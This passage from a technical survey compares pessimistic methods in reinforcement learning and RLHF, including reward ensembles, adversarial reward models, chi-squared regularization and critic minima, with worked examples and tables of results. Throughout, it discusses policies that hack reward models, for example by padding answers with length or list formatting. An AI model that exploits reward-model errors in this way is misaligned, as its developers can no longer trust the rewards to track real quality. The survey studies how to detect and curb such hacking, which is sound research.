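| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.66 | −6.15 |

At β = 10, the wrong answer still ranks first, as it does with the mean score. At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives it −6.15, far below the lowest score from any model, so the uncertainty-weighted rule can be more pessimistic than the worst case.

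Hahami and colleagues propose using the weight of the policy's KL penalty as β, which would leave no separate w to tune. Earlier experiments give reason to doubt this default. Coste and colleagues obtained good PPO results with a KL weight of 0.01 and values of w such as 0.1 and 0.5, but the formula gives w = 50 for that KL weight. The framework allows a separate factor to adjust the adversary's strength, but developers would then have to tune that factor. The variance is also hard to estimate from few models. With five, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71 per cent.

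The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the default experimentally. The default's overhead comes from the underlying estimate, which uses either an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer. The formula can't recover information that p lacks. For example, if all the models overrate a response by the same amount, p is narrow and centred on the wrong value.

The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward to μ + σ²/(2β). It comes from averaging over possible rewards without an adversary. Pessimism therefore comes from the decision to guard against the worst plausible reward, not from uncertainty alone.

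### Training the reward model against an adversary

An ensemble contains only the few reward models that ordinary training happened to produce. All of them may reward long answers, even if another model would fit the same human preference data without rewarding length. Adversarial training searches for such a model by lowering the scores of the answers the policy is currently most likely to give, as far as possible while still fitting the preference data.

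Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model R and minimizes

average R of the best-of-n responses − average R of reference responses + c × preference loss

At each step, the current reward model scores n = 64 responses to each prompt. Training lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to a response from the reference policy, while the preference loss keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons. Developers then train the final policy on the resulting scores.

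The preference loss makes the reduction depend on the evidence. Suppose people preferred a response to the reference response in 75 per cent of N comparisons, and best-of-n always picks it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the preference rate that the pessimistic model predicts:

0.75 − 1/(cN)

If cN = 100, the prediction is 74 per cent, so the score hardly changes. If cN = 10, the prediction is 65 per cent. If cN is below 4, the response scores lower than the reference response, and best-of-n stops picking it. As with a lower confidence bound, the penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

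Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter policies and reward models, using a larger language model to compare the summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate against the human ones from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. The table shows the results with PPO.

| Reward model and penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
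|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary, without KL penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET, with KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET, without KL penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, while PET did not. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their account of excessive pessimism. A KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference policy even where the reward model is reliable, so it excludes good policies that are far away. PET found a good policy 114 nats from the reference, and adding the penalty to PET lowered performance by 4.8 points.

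On this task, however, the distant policy was only 0.6 points better than the policy from ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The advantage was clearer when the policy had to complete film reviews with positive sentiment. Measured by the same classifier that had labelled the training data, PET scored 98.3 and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, scored 95.0.

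PET uses only one reward model during policy training, so it needs no more memory at that stage than ordinary PPO. It needs extra computation earlier, because each fine-tuning step generates and scores 64 responses per prompt. Its theoretical guarantee resembles those of offline reinforcement learning. If the reward model can represent the true reward, the resulting best-of-n policy is nearly as good as any other best-of-n policy that the preference data cover well.

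### When the adversary learns with the policy

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, keep training the adversary during reinforcement learning. Their main algorithm, P3O, uses a preference model p, which reads two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. The policy π maximizes, and p minimizes,

p(π beats π̄) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + c × D(p₀, p)

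Here π̄ is a moving average of earlier policies, p₀ is the preference model as originally fitted, and D is a KL divergence between the predictions of p and p₀. The paper prints the last term with a minus sign, but since p minimizes the expression, the term needs a plus sign to keep p near p₀. A second algorithm, PRPO, replaces the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

Pessimism is harder to apply when comparing pairs of responses than when scoring them singly. Suppose people always prefer response 1 to response 2, and nobody has compared response 3 with either. A pessimistic reward model can give response 3 a low score. In a pairwise game, however, the opponent may play response 3, which beats response 1 under the worst plausible preference model. The policy's best defence is to play response 3 half the time, although nothing is known about it. Gupta and colleagues therefore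 restrict the opponent to responses that the data cover, and prove that the resulting policy is at worst slightly less preferred than any covered policy.

They tested this restriction only in small games with three responses. In the language experiments, they set its weight to zero because the reference policy already resembled the data. The preference models had 3 billion parameters for Reddit summaries and 8 billion for a helpful assistant, and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results. The table shows how often Gemini preferred P3O's best policy to another method's best policy. REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and Nash-EMA is based on a similar game without pessimism.

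| P3O against | Summaries | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% |

P3O lost to Nash-EMA on the assistant task, but Nash-EMA's answers were 40 to 50 per cent longer and more than half of them were lists. P3O did much better against Nash-EMA when the judging criteria included concision as well as helpfulness. Almost all of REINFORCE's answers were lists. P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the data, and their summaries settled at about the average length of the summaries people preferred.

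Eisenstein and colleagues found some hacks in every member of their ensembles, including list formatting and length. The adversary has an advantage here because it can lower the reward for lists whenever the comparisons don't firmly support that reward. REINFORCE ended up closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, yet it exploited length more, so a small KL divergence doesn't prove that a policy isn't hacking.

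P3O needs more memory than PET because it trains a second large model alongside the policy. Training with a common optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for running a model, so an 8-billion-parameter preference model takes about 128 gigabytes instead of 16. P3O also needs memory for the original preference model and the moving average of the policy.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar tokens

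Dai and colleagues return to the critic, but use it to keep the policy within the reward model's training data. Their reward model keeps its language-model head, which learns to predict the next token in those data. Its prediction, the *behaviour policy*, shows whether a token is familiar at that point in the text. Their algorithm, BSPO (behaviour-supported policy optimization), uses the target

Q(s, a) = ordinary bootstrapped target, if the behaviour policy gives token a a probability above 0

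Q(s, a) = lowest possible return, otherwise

A neural network never outputs a probability of exactly 0, so an implementation has to treat very small probabilities as 0. Once the policy uses only familiar tokens, the rule leaves the targets for those tokens unchanged, unlike CQL. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy then improves until it is the best one that uses only familiar tokens.

The evidence supports the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar text. The reward model agreed with a larger judge on 75.9 per cent of response pairs made up only of familiar tokens, but on 58.1 per cent of pairs with unfamiliar tokens. The share of responses with unfamiliar tokens grew during ordinary PPO training but stayed low under BSPO. With reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the reward assigned by the judge kept rising under BSPO and finished higher than with ensembles or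 KL penalties. BSPO also avoided hacking at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could.

The paper reports negligible extra memory and computation, because one network predicts both the reward and the familiar tokens. But the method depends on bootstrapping, so with the standard GAE formula at λ = 1, a low value after an unfamiliar token would no longer count against that token.

A response can also exploit the reward model using only familiar tokens. In the assistant data of Eisenstein and colleagues, 8 per cent of answers were lists. A behaviour policy trained on those data would therefore give list markers a positive probability, so BSPO's rule would not penalize a policy that used them in every answer.

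### Chi-squared regularization

DPO uses the fact that if a policy π is optimal for a reward under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the reward for a response must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly. DPO has no explicit reward model to make pessimistic, but it can still overestimate responses that the data barely cover.

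Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic version, χPO, in 2024. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref. This corresponds to adding a penalty on the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = average over π_ref of (π/π_ref)² − 1

which bounds how far the policy can exploit errors. Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average overestimate on the new policy's responses is at most

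ε × √(1 + χ²)

A policy with a small χ² divergence can't gain much from reward model errors, wherever they are. An ensemble is unnecessary because the divergence bounds the uncertainty.

The KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare responses than χ² does. If a policy raises the probability of one response from 0.0001 to 0.5, the KL divergence is only 3.9 nats, but χ² is about 2,500. With ε = 0.1, the overestimate reaches its maximum of 5.0 if all the error is on that response. Where the optimal policy under a KL penalty would raise a response's probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the combined KL and χ² penalty allows a factor z of only 7.9, the solution to z + ln z = 10.

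χPO needs no more models than DPO, but its guarantee depends on coverage in two ways. Some good policy must have a small χ² divergence from the reference policy, and the reference policy must have generated the compared responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that the second condition often fails. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the responses come from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. A small χ² from the developers' own model then says little about which responses people have compared.

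*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that staying close to the initial model can give too little pessimism in both DPO and χPO, because statistical noise can make a poor, rarely compared response look good. This result can hold alongside χPO's guarantee if the initial model didn't produce the data. In practice, χPO has shown no consistent advantage over DPO. In Xu and colleagues' own implementation, χPO scored 39.2 per cent on summaries against DPO's 38.8, but 92.8 on film reviews against DPO's 95.0.

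### An ensemble of policies

Barla and colleagues avoid the need to know where the data came from by returning to an ensemble. Their algorithm, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains one DPO policy on each, using a modified loss that makes smaller claims about how much better the preferred response is. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to

min(π₁(y | x), …, π_L(y | x))

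apart from a correction that puts the members on a common scale. Since each DPO policy implies a reward, this corresponds to training on the worst-case reward under a KL penalty.

Suppose two ensemble members give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, a second answer 0.30 and 0.05, and a strange one 0.10 and 0.45. The minima are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, which sum to 0.65. Normalizing them gives the strange answer a probability of 0.15, whereas averaging the members' probabilities would give it 0.28.

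PEPO can't add up the minima over all possible texts, so it uses rejection sampling. One member generates a response, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to the response, divided by the probability the generating member assigns to it. In this example, PEPO accepts 65 per cent of responses, so it needs about 1.5 attempts per answer. The number of attempts rises as the members disagree more, and long responses can make it much larger. A faster version approximates the normalization one token at a time.

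PEPO's ensemble members are LoRA adapters on one base model, so they use a moderate amount of memory, but every member has to evaluate each attempt when the system generates text. Splitting the data among members can also make them worse. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all the data because members trained on less data performed worse. According to PEPO's theory, the ensemble should be as small as possible while still guaranteeing pessimism. The guarantee applies to finite sets of prompts and responses and requires good coverage of only one good policy. In experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO consistently outperformed DPO.

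These guarantees for preference training apply to a fixed dataset. Developers often follow such training with reinforcement learning on new responses, where the policy can still move towards responses outside its reward model's training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking during this later stage, even though it keeps the policy closer to the reference model at first.

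## When does pessimism help, and when does it only slow learning?

Low estimates keep a policy away from overvalued actions, but also from good actions that it has hardly tried. Which effect matters more depends on whether new data corrects the agent's mistakes. An agent that learns online collects data with its own policy, so it soon tries an overvalued action and sees the real reward, but it may never try an undervalued one. Training on a fixed log or against a frozen reward model corrects neither kind of mistake.

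### What a mistake costs online and offline

Suppose action A is worth 0.5 and the agent knows this. It always picks the action with the higher estimate, and each try of action B moves B's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward. If B is worth 0 but its estimate starts at 1, the agent picks B seven times before the estimate falls below 0.5, and loses 3.5 in total. If B is worth 1 but its estimate starts at 0, the agent never picks B and loses 0.5 at every step, or 500 over 1,000 steps. Random exploration limits this loss. An agent that acts at random on 10 per cent of steps tries B about once in 20 steps, so it needs 140 steps on average for the seven tries that raise B's estimate above 0.5, and loses about 66 in that time.

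A penalty for uncertainty can cause this second mistake even when the estimate is right. Suppose B has averaged 1 over four tries, and the agent subtracts 1.2/√n from an average over n tries. B's lower bound is 0.4, so the agent stays with A. Two more tries would have raised the bound to 0.51, but the agent never makes them, so the penalty never shrinks. Kamil Ciosek and colleagues called this *pessimistic underexploration* in 2019. Their algorithm trains the critic with the lower bound but explores with an upper bound.

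Offline, the same caution can help. Suppose 90 per cent of unfamiliar actions are worth 0 and 10 per cent are worth 1, and each estimate is either 0 or 1 and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If B's estimate is 1, the probability that B is worth 1 is only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent. The table shows the average gain from starting with B instead of A.

| Uses | Online, where one try reveals B's true value | Offline or with a frozen reward model |
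|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 3 | +0.12 | −0.58 |
| 100 | +15.0 | −19.2 |

The online agent returns to A if B turns out to be worse, so it risks only a small loss for a chance of a lasting gain. A frozen reward model gives B a score of 1 every time, so trying B again only seems to confirm the mistaken score. PPO against such a model therefore belongs in the last column, even though the policy keeps generating new text.

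The offline result also depends on Buckman and colleagues' assumption that poor actions far outnumber good ones. If half of all unfamiliar actions were worth 1, an estimate of 1 would be right 80 per cent of the time, and avoiding B would lose 0.3 per use.

### The same bias in a good room and a bad one

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, tested the exploration argument in a task much like the robot's corridor. One action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a room with eight actions, each of which pays a fixed mean plus noise spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The mean was +0.1 in one version and −0.1 in the other. (The paper's text has ±1, but its figure has ±0.1, which fits the results better, since a mean of +1 would rule out negative rewards.)

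Their algorithm keeps N critics, takes the minimum over critics for each action and then the maximum over actions. With N = 1 it is ordinary Q-learning. For M equally good actions whose errors are uniform between −u and u, the bias is

γu(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × M/(M + 1/N)

With eight actions and γ = 1, this gives +0.78u for one critic, +0.40u for two, −0.06u for four and −0.44u for eight.

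In the good room, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because overestimation drew it into the room. Pessimism only slowed Maxmin Q-learning, which still moved towards the best policy with two, four, six or eight critics. Double Q-learning underestimated the room so much that it settled on a worse policy. In the bad room, the order reversed. Every method found the best policy, with Double Q-learning first, followed by the versions of Maxmin with the most critics. Each result is an average of 5,000 runs.

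Apart from any effect on exploration, taking the minimum of several critics can also help by reducing variance. In Lan and colleagues' model, the minimum varies less than a single estimate, and with eight or more critics, this holds even when the critics have to share the data. They also tested Mountain Car, a simple driving task, adding noise to the rewards without changing their mean. With extreme noise, Q-learning and a version that averages its critics failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin, which uses the minimum, was much more stable. Better results with a minimum therefore don't prove that overestimation was the problem.

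In robot control, too, whether pessimism helps depends on the task. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained optimistic and pessimistic versions of one actor-critic algorithm, with ten seeds each. The optimistic version did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. *Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning for Continous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the minimum, mean and maximum of TD3's two critics as targets. The minimum gave the highest returns on Ant, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid within the available training time.

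### Minimum or mean?

Those experiments used plain networks. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, asked whether the minimum is still useful when the critic's network is better behaved. They trained 64 versions of SAC on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, mostly locomotion, and seven from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. Each version combined at most one method from each of three groups:

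- pessimism, by clipped double Q-learning or one of two adaptive methods
- network regularization, by layer normalization, spectral normalization or weight decay
- protection of the network's ability to keep learning, for example by resetting all its weights from time to time.

One study measured overestimation as the critic's estimate minus the average of five Monte Carlo returns. Layer and spectral normalization reduced it more than the methods designed to do so. Adding pessimism to agents that already used network regularization or resets usually lowered their returns.

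Layer normalization rescales the activations in a layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A vector of d such activations has length √d, so a final layer with weights w can't output more than √d times the length of w, apart from learned scale factors and an offset. Without normalization, a network doesn't have this limit and can extrapolate to very large values for unfamiliar actions. Normalization limits these values without subtracting anything from the estimates of uncertain but ordinary actions.

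Clipped double Q-learning helped with locomotion in the Control Suite but clearly hurt in MetaWorld. Overestimation was common in the Control Suite, while in most MetaWorld tasks the critics overestimated and underestimated about equally, so a lower target would often have made the error worse. On a hopping task, taking the minimum of the two critics hurt performance, and neither resets nor layer normalization fixed this. On two tasks with a simulated dog, the choice of pessimistic method hardly mattered once the agent used both resets and layer normalization.

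Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) developed BRO in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*. BRO is a version of SAC whose critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number. It uses layer normalization, weight decay and resets, and it computes targets from the mean of the critics instead of SAC's usual minimum. Restoring the minimum was among the three most damaging changes they tried, along with shrinking the critic and making only one update per step. The optimistic settings helped most early in training and with smaller critics, which suggests that the minimum did harm partly by slowing learning.

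BRO also shows that whether the mean works depends on the network. On the dog tasks, the researchers kept the algorithm but replaced its network with a plain one. The average value estimate rose to about 120,000, although the final policy earned only 167 points per episode. With BRO's own network, the average estimate was 58 and the final policy earned 764 points per episode.

Two studies of humanoid robots suggest the same conclusion. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained TD3 with many simulated robots in parallel and batches of 32,768 steps. Their critic had no layer normalization, and the minimum generally worked better than the mean, though they advise tuning this choice for each task. Seven months later, an overlapping team added layer normalization and found that the mean worked better for both TD3 and SAC (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Sim-to-Real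 Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*). The published comparison covers only one task, walking on rough ground.

Taking the minimum of two critics therefore seems most useful when nothing else stops a critic from extrapolating wildly. Transformers contain normalization layers, which might explain why AsyPPO found that the mean of two critics beats the minimum, but the λ = 1 setting is a simpler explanation.

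### Tuning pessimism during training

If the best degree of pessimism depends on the task and the stage of training, an algorithm could adjust it as it learns. To do so, it needs a signal that the current degree is wrong, and three methods each use a different signal.

Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), from Moskovitz and colleagues, uses the agent's own returns to choose how pessimistic to be. It treats the choice among a short list of degrees of pessimism as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. It picks degrees that lead to good episodes more often. Returns measure what the designers of a control task care about, but they are noisy, and the method can only pick from the list.

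Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the bias instead. Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), subtracts β times the average gap between critics, and β = 0.5 with two critics reproduces the minimum. It then compares two numbers for every stored action:

bias estimate = (reward + γ × penalized value of the next state) − current estimate for the stored action

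β rises when the average is positive and falls when it is negative. The policy didn't choose the stored actions based on their current estimates, so Cetin and Celiktutan assume those estimates are unbiased. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail once the critic has trained on inflated targets. In the robot's corridor, the critic first values the room at 1.04. Once it has also learned a value of 1.04 for opening the door, the difference is zero, and GPL would detect no bias.

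*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive ensemble aggregation (AEA), which uses only the sign of a similar comparison. If most targets in a batch are above the current estimates, AEA makes the next targets more pessimistic, and if most are below, it makes them less pessimistic. A separate parameter, which moves in the opposite direction, sets the value estimate that the actor is trained to maximize. In the experiments, the targets ended up pessimistic, while the actor's estimate usually stayed neutral or became optimistic, so the actor could still explore.

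The published results favour adaptation, but not uniformly. GPL reached a score of 5,000 on Humanoid more than nine times as fast as SAC. Cetin and Celiktutan measured the bias in ten runs of each of two SAC variants and found that it changed with the task, the training stage and the random seed, which supports their case against any fixed penalty. But in the 64-version comparison, Nauman and colleagues found GPL the least robust of the three pessimistic methods. TOP was the exception, doing well mainly on the Control Suite.

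Werge and colleagues' comparison also shows how much excessive pessimism can reduce returns in online learning. Every algorithm in the next table has ten critics and makes 20 updates per step. The scores are returns after 300,000 steps, averaged over ten seeds with the extremes left out.

| Task | SAC-N, minimum of all ten | REDQ, minimum of random pairs | AEA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 4,828 | 4,744 |
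| Hopper | 2,063 | 3,415 | 3,555 |
| Humanoid | 5,341 | 5,404 | 5,376 |
| Walker2d | 1,035 | 4,749 | 4,652 |
| Hopper-stand | 0 | 109 | 935 |
| Humanoid-walk | 2 | 454 | 484 |

An and colleagues used SAC-N successfully on fixed logs. Online, it learned almost nothing on several tasks, although it finished level with the other methods on Humanoid. AEA beat REDQ on 10 of the 14 tasks in the full comparison. Since REDQ's fixed rule is only mildly pessimistic, most of AEA's improvement over SAC-N comes from avoiding extreme pessimism rather than from adjusting the degree of pessimism.

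None of these signals would be safe with a frozen reward model. TOP would favour whichever setting raised the proxy reward fastest, even if it did so by reward hacking. GPL and AEA compare value estimates with one another, all of which would contain the reward model's errors.

### Implicit pessimism in off-policy reasoning

A language model trained with a verifier can also be pessimistic without a critic or an ensemble. Large training systems often learn from an older policy's responses, and some recent methods do so without the noisy probability ratios. One of them is OAPL, which Daniel Ritter and colleagues published in 2026. It minimizes the average over old responses of

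(β log(π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) − A(x, y))²

where A is the response's advantage and β sets how strongly the loss resists change.

If each response could reach its target separately, its probability would grow by a factor of exp(A/β). But the new probabilities have to add up to 1. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, derived the policy that the loss favours under this constraint. The growth factor ρ of each response satisfies

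ln ρ + τₛρ = A/β

where the control parameter τₛ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up. Its sign depends on the average of exp(A/β) over the old policy's responses.

- If the average is above 1, τₛ is positive. The term τₛρ absorbs most of a large advantage, so ρ grows roughly in proportion to A/β instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this regime pessimistic.
- If the average is exactly 1, τₛ is 0 and the target is the usual optimum under a KL penalty.
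- If the average is below 1, τₛ is negative, and the target favours high-scoring responses even more than the exponential does. Small errors in A can then change it drastically.

At τₛ = 1, the equation is the same one that limits χPO's growth factors. Here, adding a constant to every advantage changes the policy that training is meant to reach, whereas it leaves an ordinary policy gradient unchanged on average.

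OAPL's theoretical advantage is r − β ln(mean of exp(r/β)), with the mean taken over a group of responses to the prompt. Within each group the exponentials average exactly 1. Averaging each response's advantage over many possible groups brings the figure below 1, by Jensen's inequality. If 10 per cent of responses are right, groups contain four and β is 0.01, it is only about 0.33. The theoretical version therefore has a negative τₛ. OAPL's implementation computes the advantage with a much larger β than it uses in the rest of the loss, which brings the advantage close to r minus the group mean and makes τₛ positive. Sakhi and colleagues argue that this adjustment works because it makes the target pessimistic. They propose a simpler advantage,

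A = r − group mean + β

and prove that it keeps τₛ at 1 or above.

How cautious the shifted target is depends on β. If the old policy again answers correctly 10 per cent of the time and groups are large, then at β = 0.1 the KL-penalized optimum would be right 99.96 per cent of the time and the shifted target only 56 per cent. At β = 0.01, the shifted target is right 99.99 per cent of the time, so it is hardly cautious.

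The experiments used Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics problems with four responses per prompt. In one set of runs, the responses came from a policy 32 updates old, and β was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The shifted version remained stable at all three values, but OAPL became unstable at the small ones, where its accuracy fell and its entropy dropped rapidly. In another set, the responses came from policies 32, 128 or 256 updates old. The shifted version again kept a reasonable entropy and reached higher accuracy, while OAPL's entropy either collapsed or grew erratically.

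These runs support the warning about negative τₛ more strongly than they support the case for caution. OAPL failed at small β, where the shifted target in the example is almost as greedy as the exponential one, so avoiding the unstable regime probably mattered more than caution did. The comparison also used OAPL's theoretical advantage with a single β, not the adjusted version that works in practice. τₛ restrains every large advantage, whether the reward came from an exact verifier or a questionable reward model, because it doesn't measure uncertainty about a particular response.

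### Exploration and optimism in text

Pessimism reduces exploration in robot control because it penalises uncertain actions, which makes rare behaviour rarer. The pessimistic objective for reasoning instead limits growth factors, which kept the entropy up by preventing a few rewarded responses from crowding out the rest.

A pessimistic reward model applies the first kind of restraint to text. Suppose a policy finds an unusual but correct solution in 1 per cent of attempts. The solution then appears at least once in 7.7 per cent of groups of eight attempts. Now suppose its score is lowered by 0.23 because the reward models disagree about it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, this reduces the solution's probability under the optimal policy about tenfold. It would then appear in only 0.8 per cent of groups of eight, and training would rarely have the chance to reinforce it.

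There is little direct evidence on how large this drawback is in practice. The reward-ensemble experiments mostly report reward and KL divergence, not the variety of responses. Final quality was worse in a few comparisons, such as when Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty to PET, which was already pessimistic.

Some researchers use optimism instead. Tengyang Xie and colleagues published exploratory preference optimization, or XPO, in 2024. It repeatedly collects comparisons of new responses and trains the policy with DPO's loss plus a term that lowers the log-probability of responses from the reference model. In DPO, β log(π/π_ref) represents a response's reward minus a term that grows with the best rewards available for the prompt. Lowering it for the reference model's responses therefore amounts to assuming that better responses exist. The policy then moves probability to other responses,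 and new comparisons show whether they are better. PET's training loss has the opposite effect, making training more pessimistic.

Xie and colleagues proved that XPO can find a nearly optimal policy even when the initial model rarely produces good responses, provided that exploration is feasible. In preliminary experiments, it needed fewer samples than versions of DPO without the extra term. But XPO relies on fresh judgements. With a frozen reward model, the same optimism would lead the policy to overrated responses, and no new judgements would correct their scores. Even with fresh data, optimism has a limit. Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards tractable optimism in model-based reinforcement learning* that an optimistic estimate has to exceed the true value, but not by so much that it becomes inaccurate.

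### How to tell useful pessimism from slow learning

A pessimistic run that avoids a collapse may have found a better policy, or it may not yet have reached the point where the collapse begins. The simplest check starts with a run without pessimism. Researchers can compare the critic's estimates with Monte Carlo returns, as Nauman and colleagues did, for the actions the policy currently favours. If the estimates are no higher than the returns on average, there is no average overestimation to correct, though some actions may still be overrated relative to others. When the reward comes from a frozen model, the returns contain that model's errors, so researchers have to compare the estimates with human judgements or a reliable verifier instead.

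True reward should also be compared at equal KL divergence. Suppose it follows Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, which in this example is d(2 − ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In an ordinary run, d grows at a constant rate and reaches 8 after 1,000 steps. In a second run, d grows half as fast. In a third, d grows as fast as in the ordinary run, but the reward model is better, so the curve is d(2 − 0.7 ln d).

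| Step | Ordinary run | Half speed | Better reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.61 at d = 2 | 2.00 at d = 1 | 3.03 at d = 2 |
| 500 | 2.45 at d = 4 | 2.61 at d = 2 | 4.12 at d = 4 |
| 1,000 | −0.64 at d = 8 | 2.45 at d = 4 | 4.36 at d = 8 |

At step 1,000, the slow run looks far better than the ordinary one. At d = 4, however, both score 2.45, and both curves peak at 2.72. Only the better reward model raises the score at equal distance. Comparing runs at equal distance can still mislead when a method changes the text in ways that increase KL divergence but don't affect quality. PET's good policy, for instance, was far from the reference. Researchers should also compare the highest true reward that each run reaches at any distance.

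A separate condition is that an ensemble should beat a single larger model that uses the same compute, not just one of its own members. An ensemble of five reward models takes about as much compute to run as one model five times the size, and larger reward models also reduce hacking. In control tasks, this kind of comparison changed the recommended design. A 26-million-parameter critic in BRO, with one update per step, outperformed a small critic with 15 updates per step and took a third of the time.

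Early results can mislead in either direction. In online training, a pessimistic agent may start slowly and still catch up, as SAC-N did on Humanoid, or it may never learn, as on Ant. GPL's ninefold speed-up on Humanoid doesn't show what level SAC would eventually reach. When the reward model is flawed, a policy that exploits it can look best until its true reward starts to fall. Runs therefore need to continue until their curves flatten or turn down.

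Pessimism can have the same effect as a lower learning rate, so experiments need to compare the two. If a penalty halves every advantage, plain gradient ascent takes steps half as large, exactly as it would at half the learning rate. Common optimizers rescale the gradients, so the match is not exact in practice, and researchers have to run the comparison instead of calculating it. Sakhi and colleagues used the same learning rate for every run, so their results don't show whether a lower one would have stabilized OAPL. Coste and colleagues came closer to a fair test when they used a single reward model and strengthened the KL penalty until performance stopped declining. The resulting policy was considerably worse than the one trained with an ensemble, which suggests that the ensemble did more than slow learning.

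Stopping training earlier tests whether pessimism only slows learning, and it requires almost no extra training. Researchers save checkpoints at regular intervals from a run without pessimism, choose the one with the highest true reward on one set of prompts, and score it on another. If that checkpoint matches the best pessimistic policy, pessimism has not produced a better one. Pessimism may still be worth using, because choosing the stopping point requires repeated measurements of true reward. A developer who can't make those measurements is safer with a run whose quality does not collapse.
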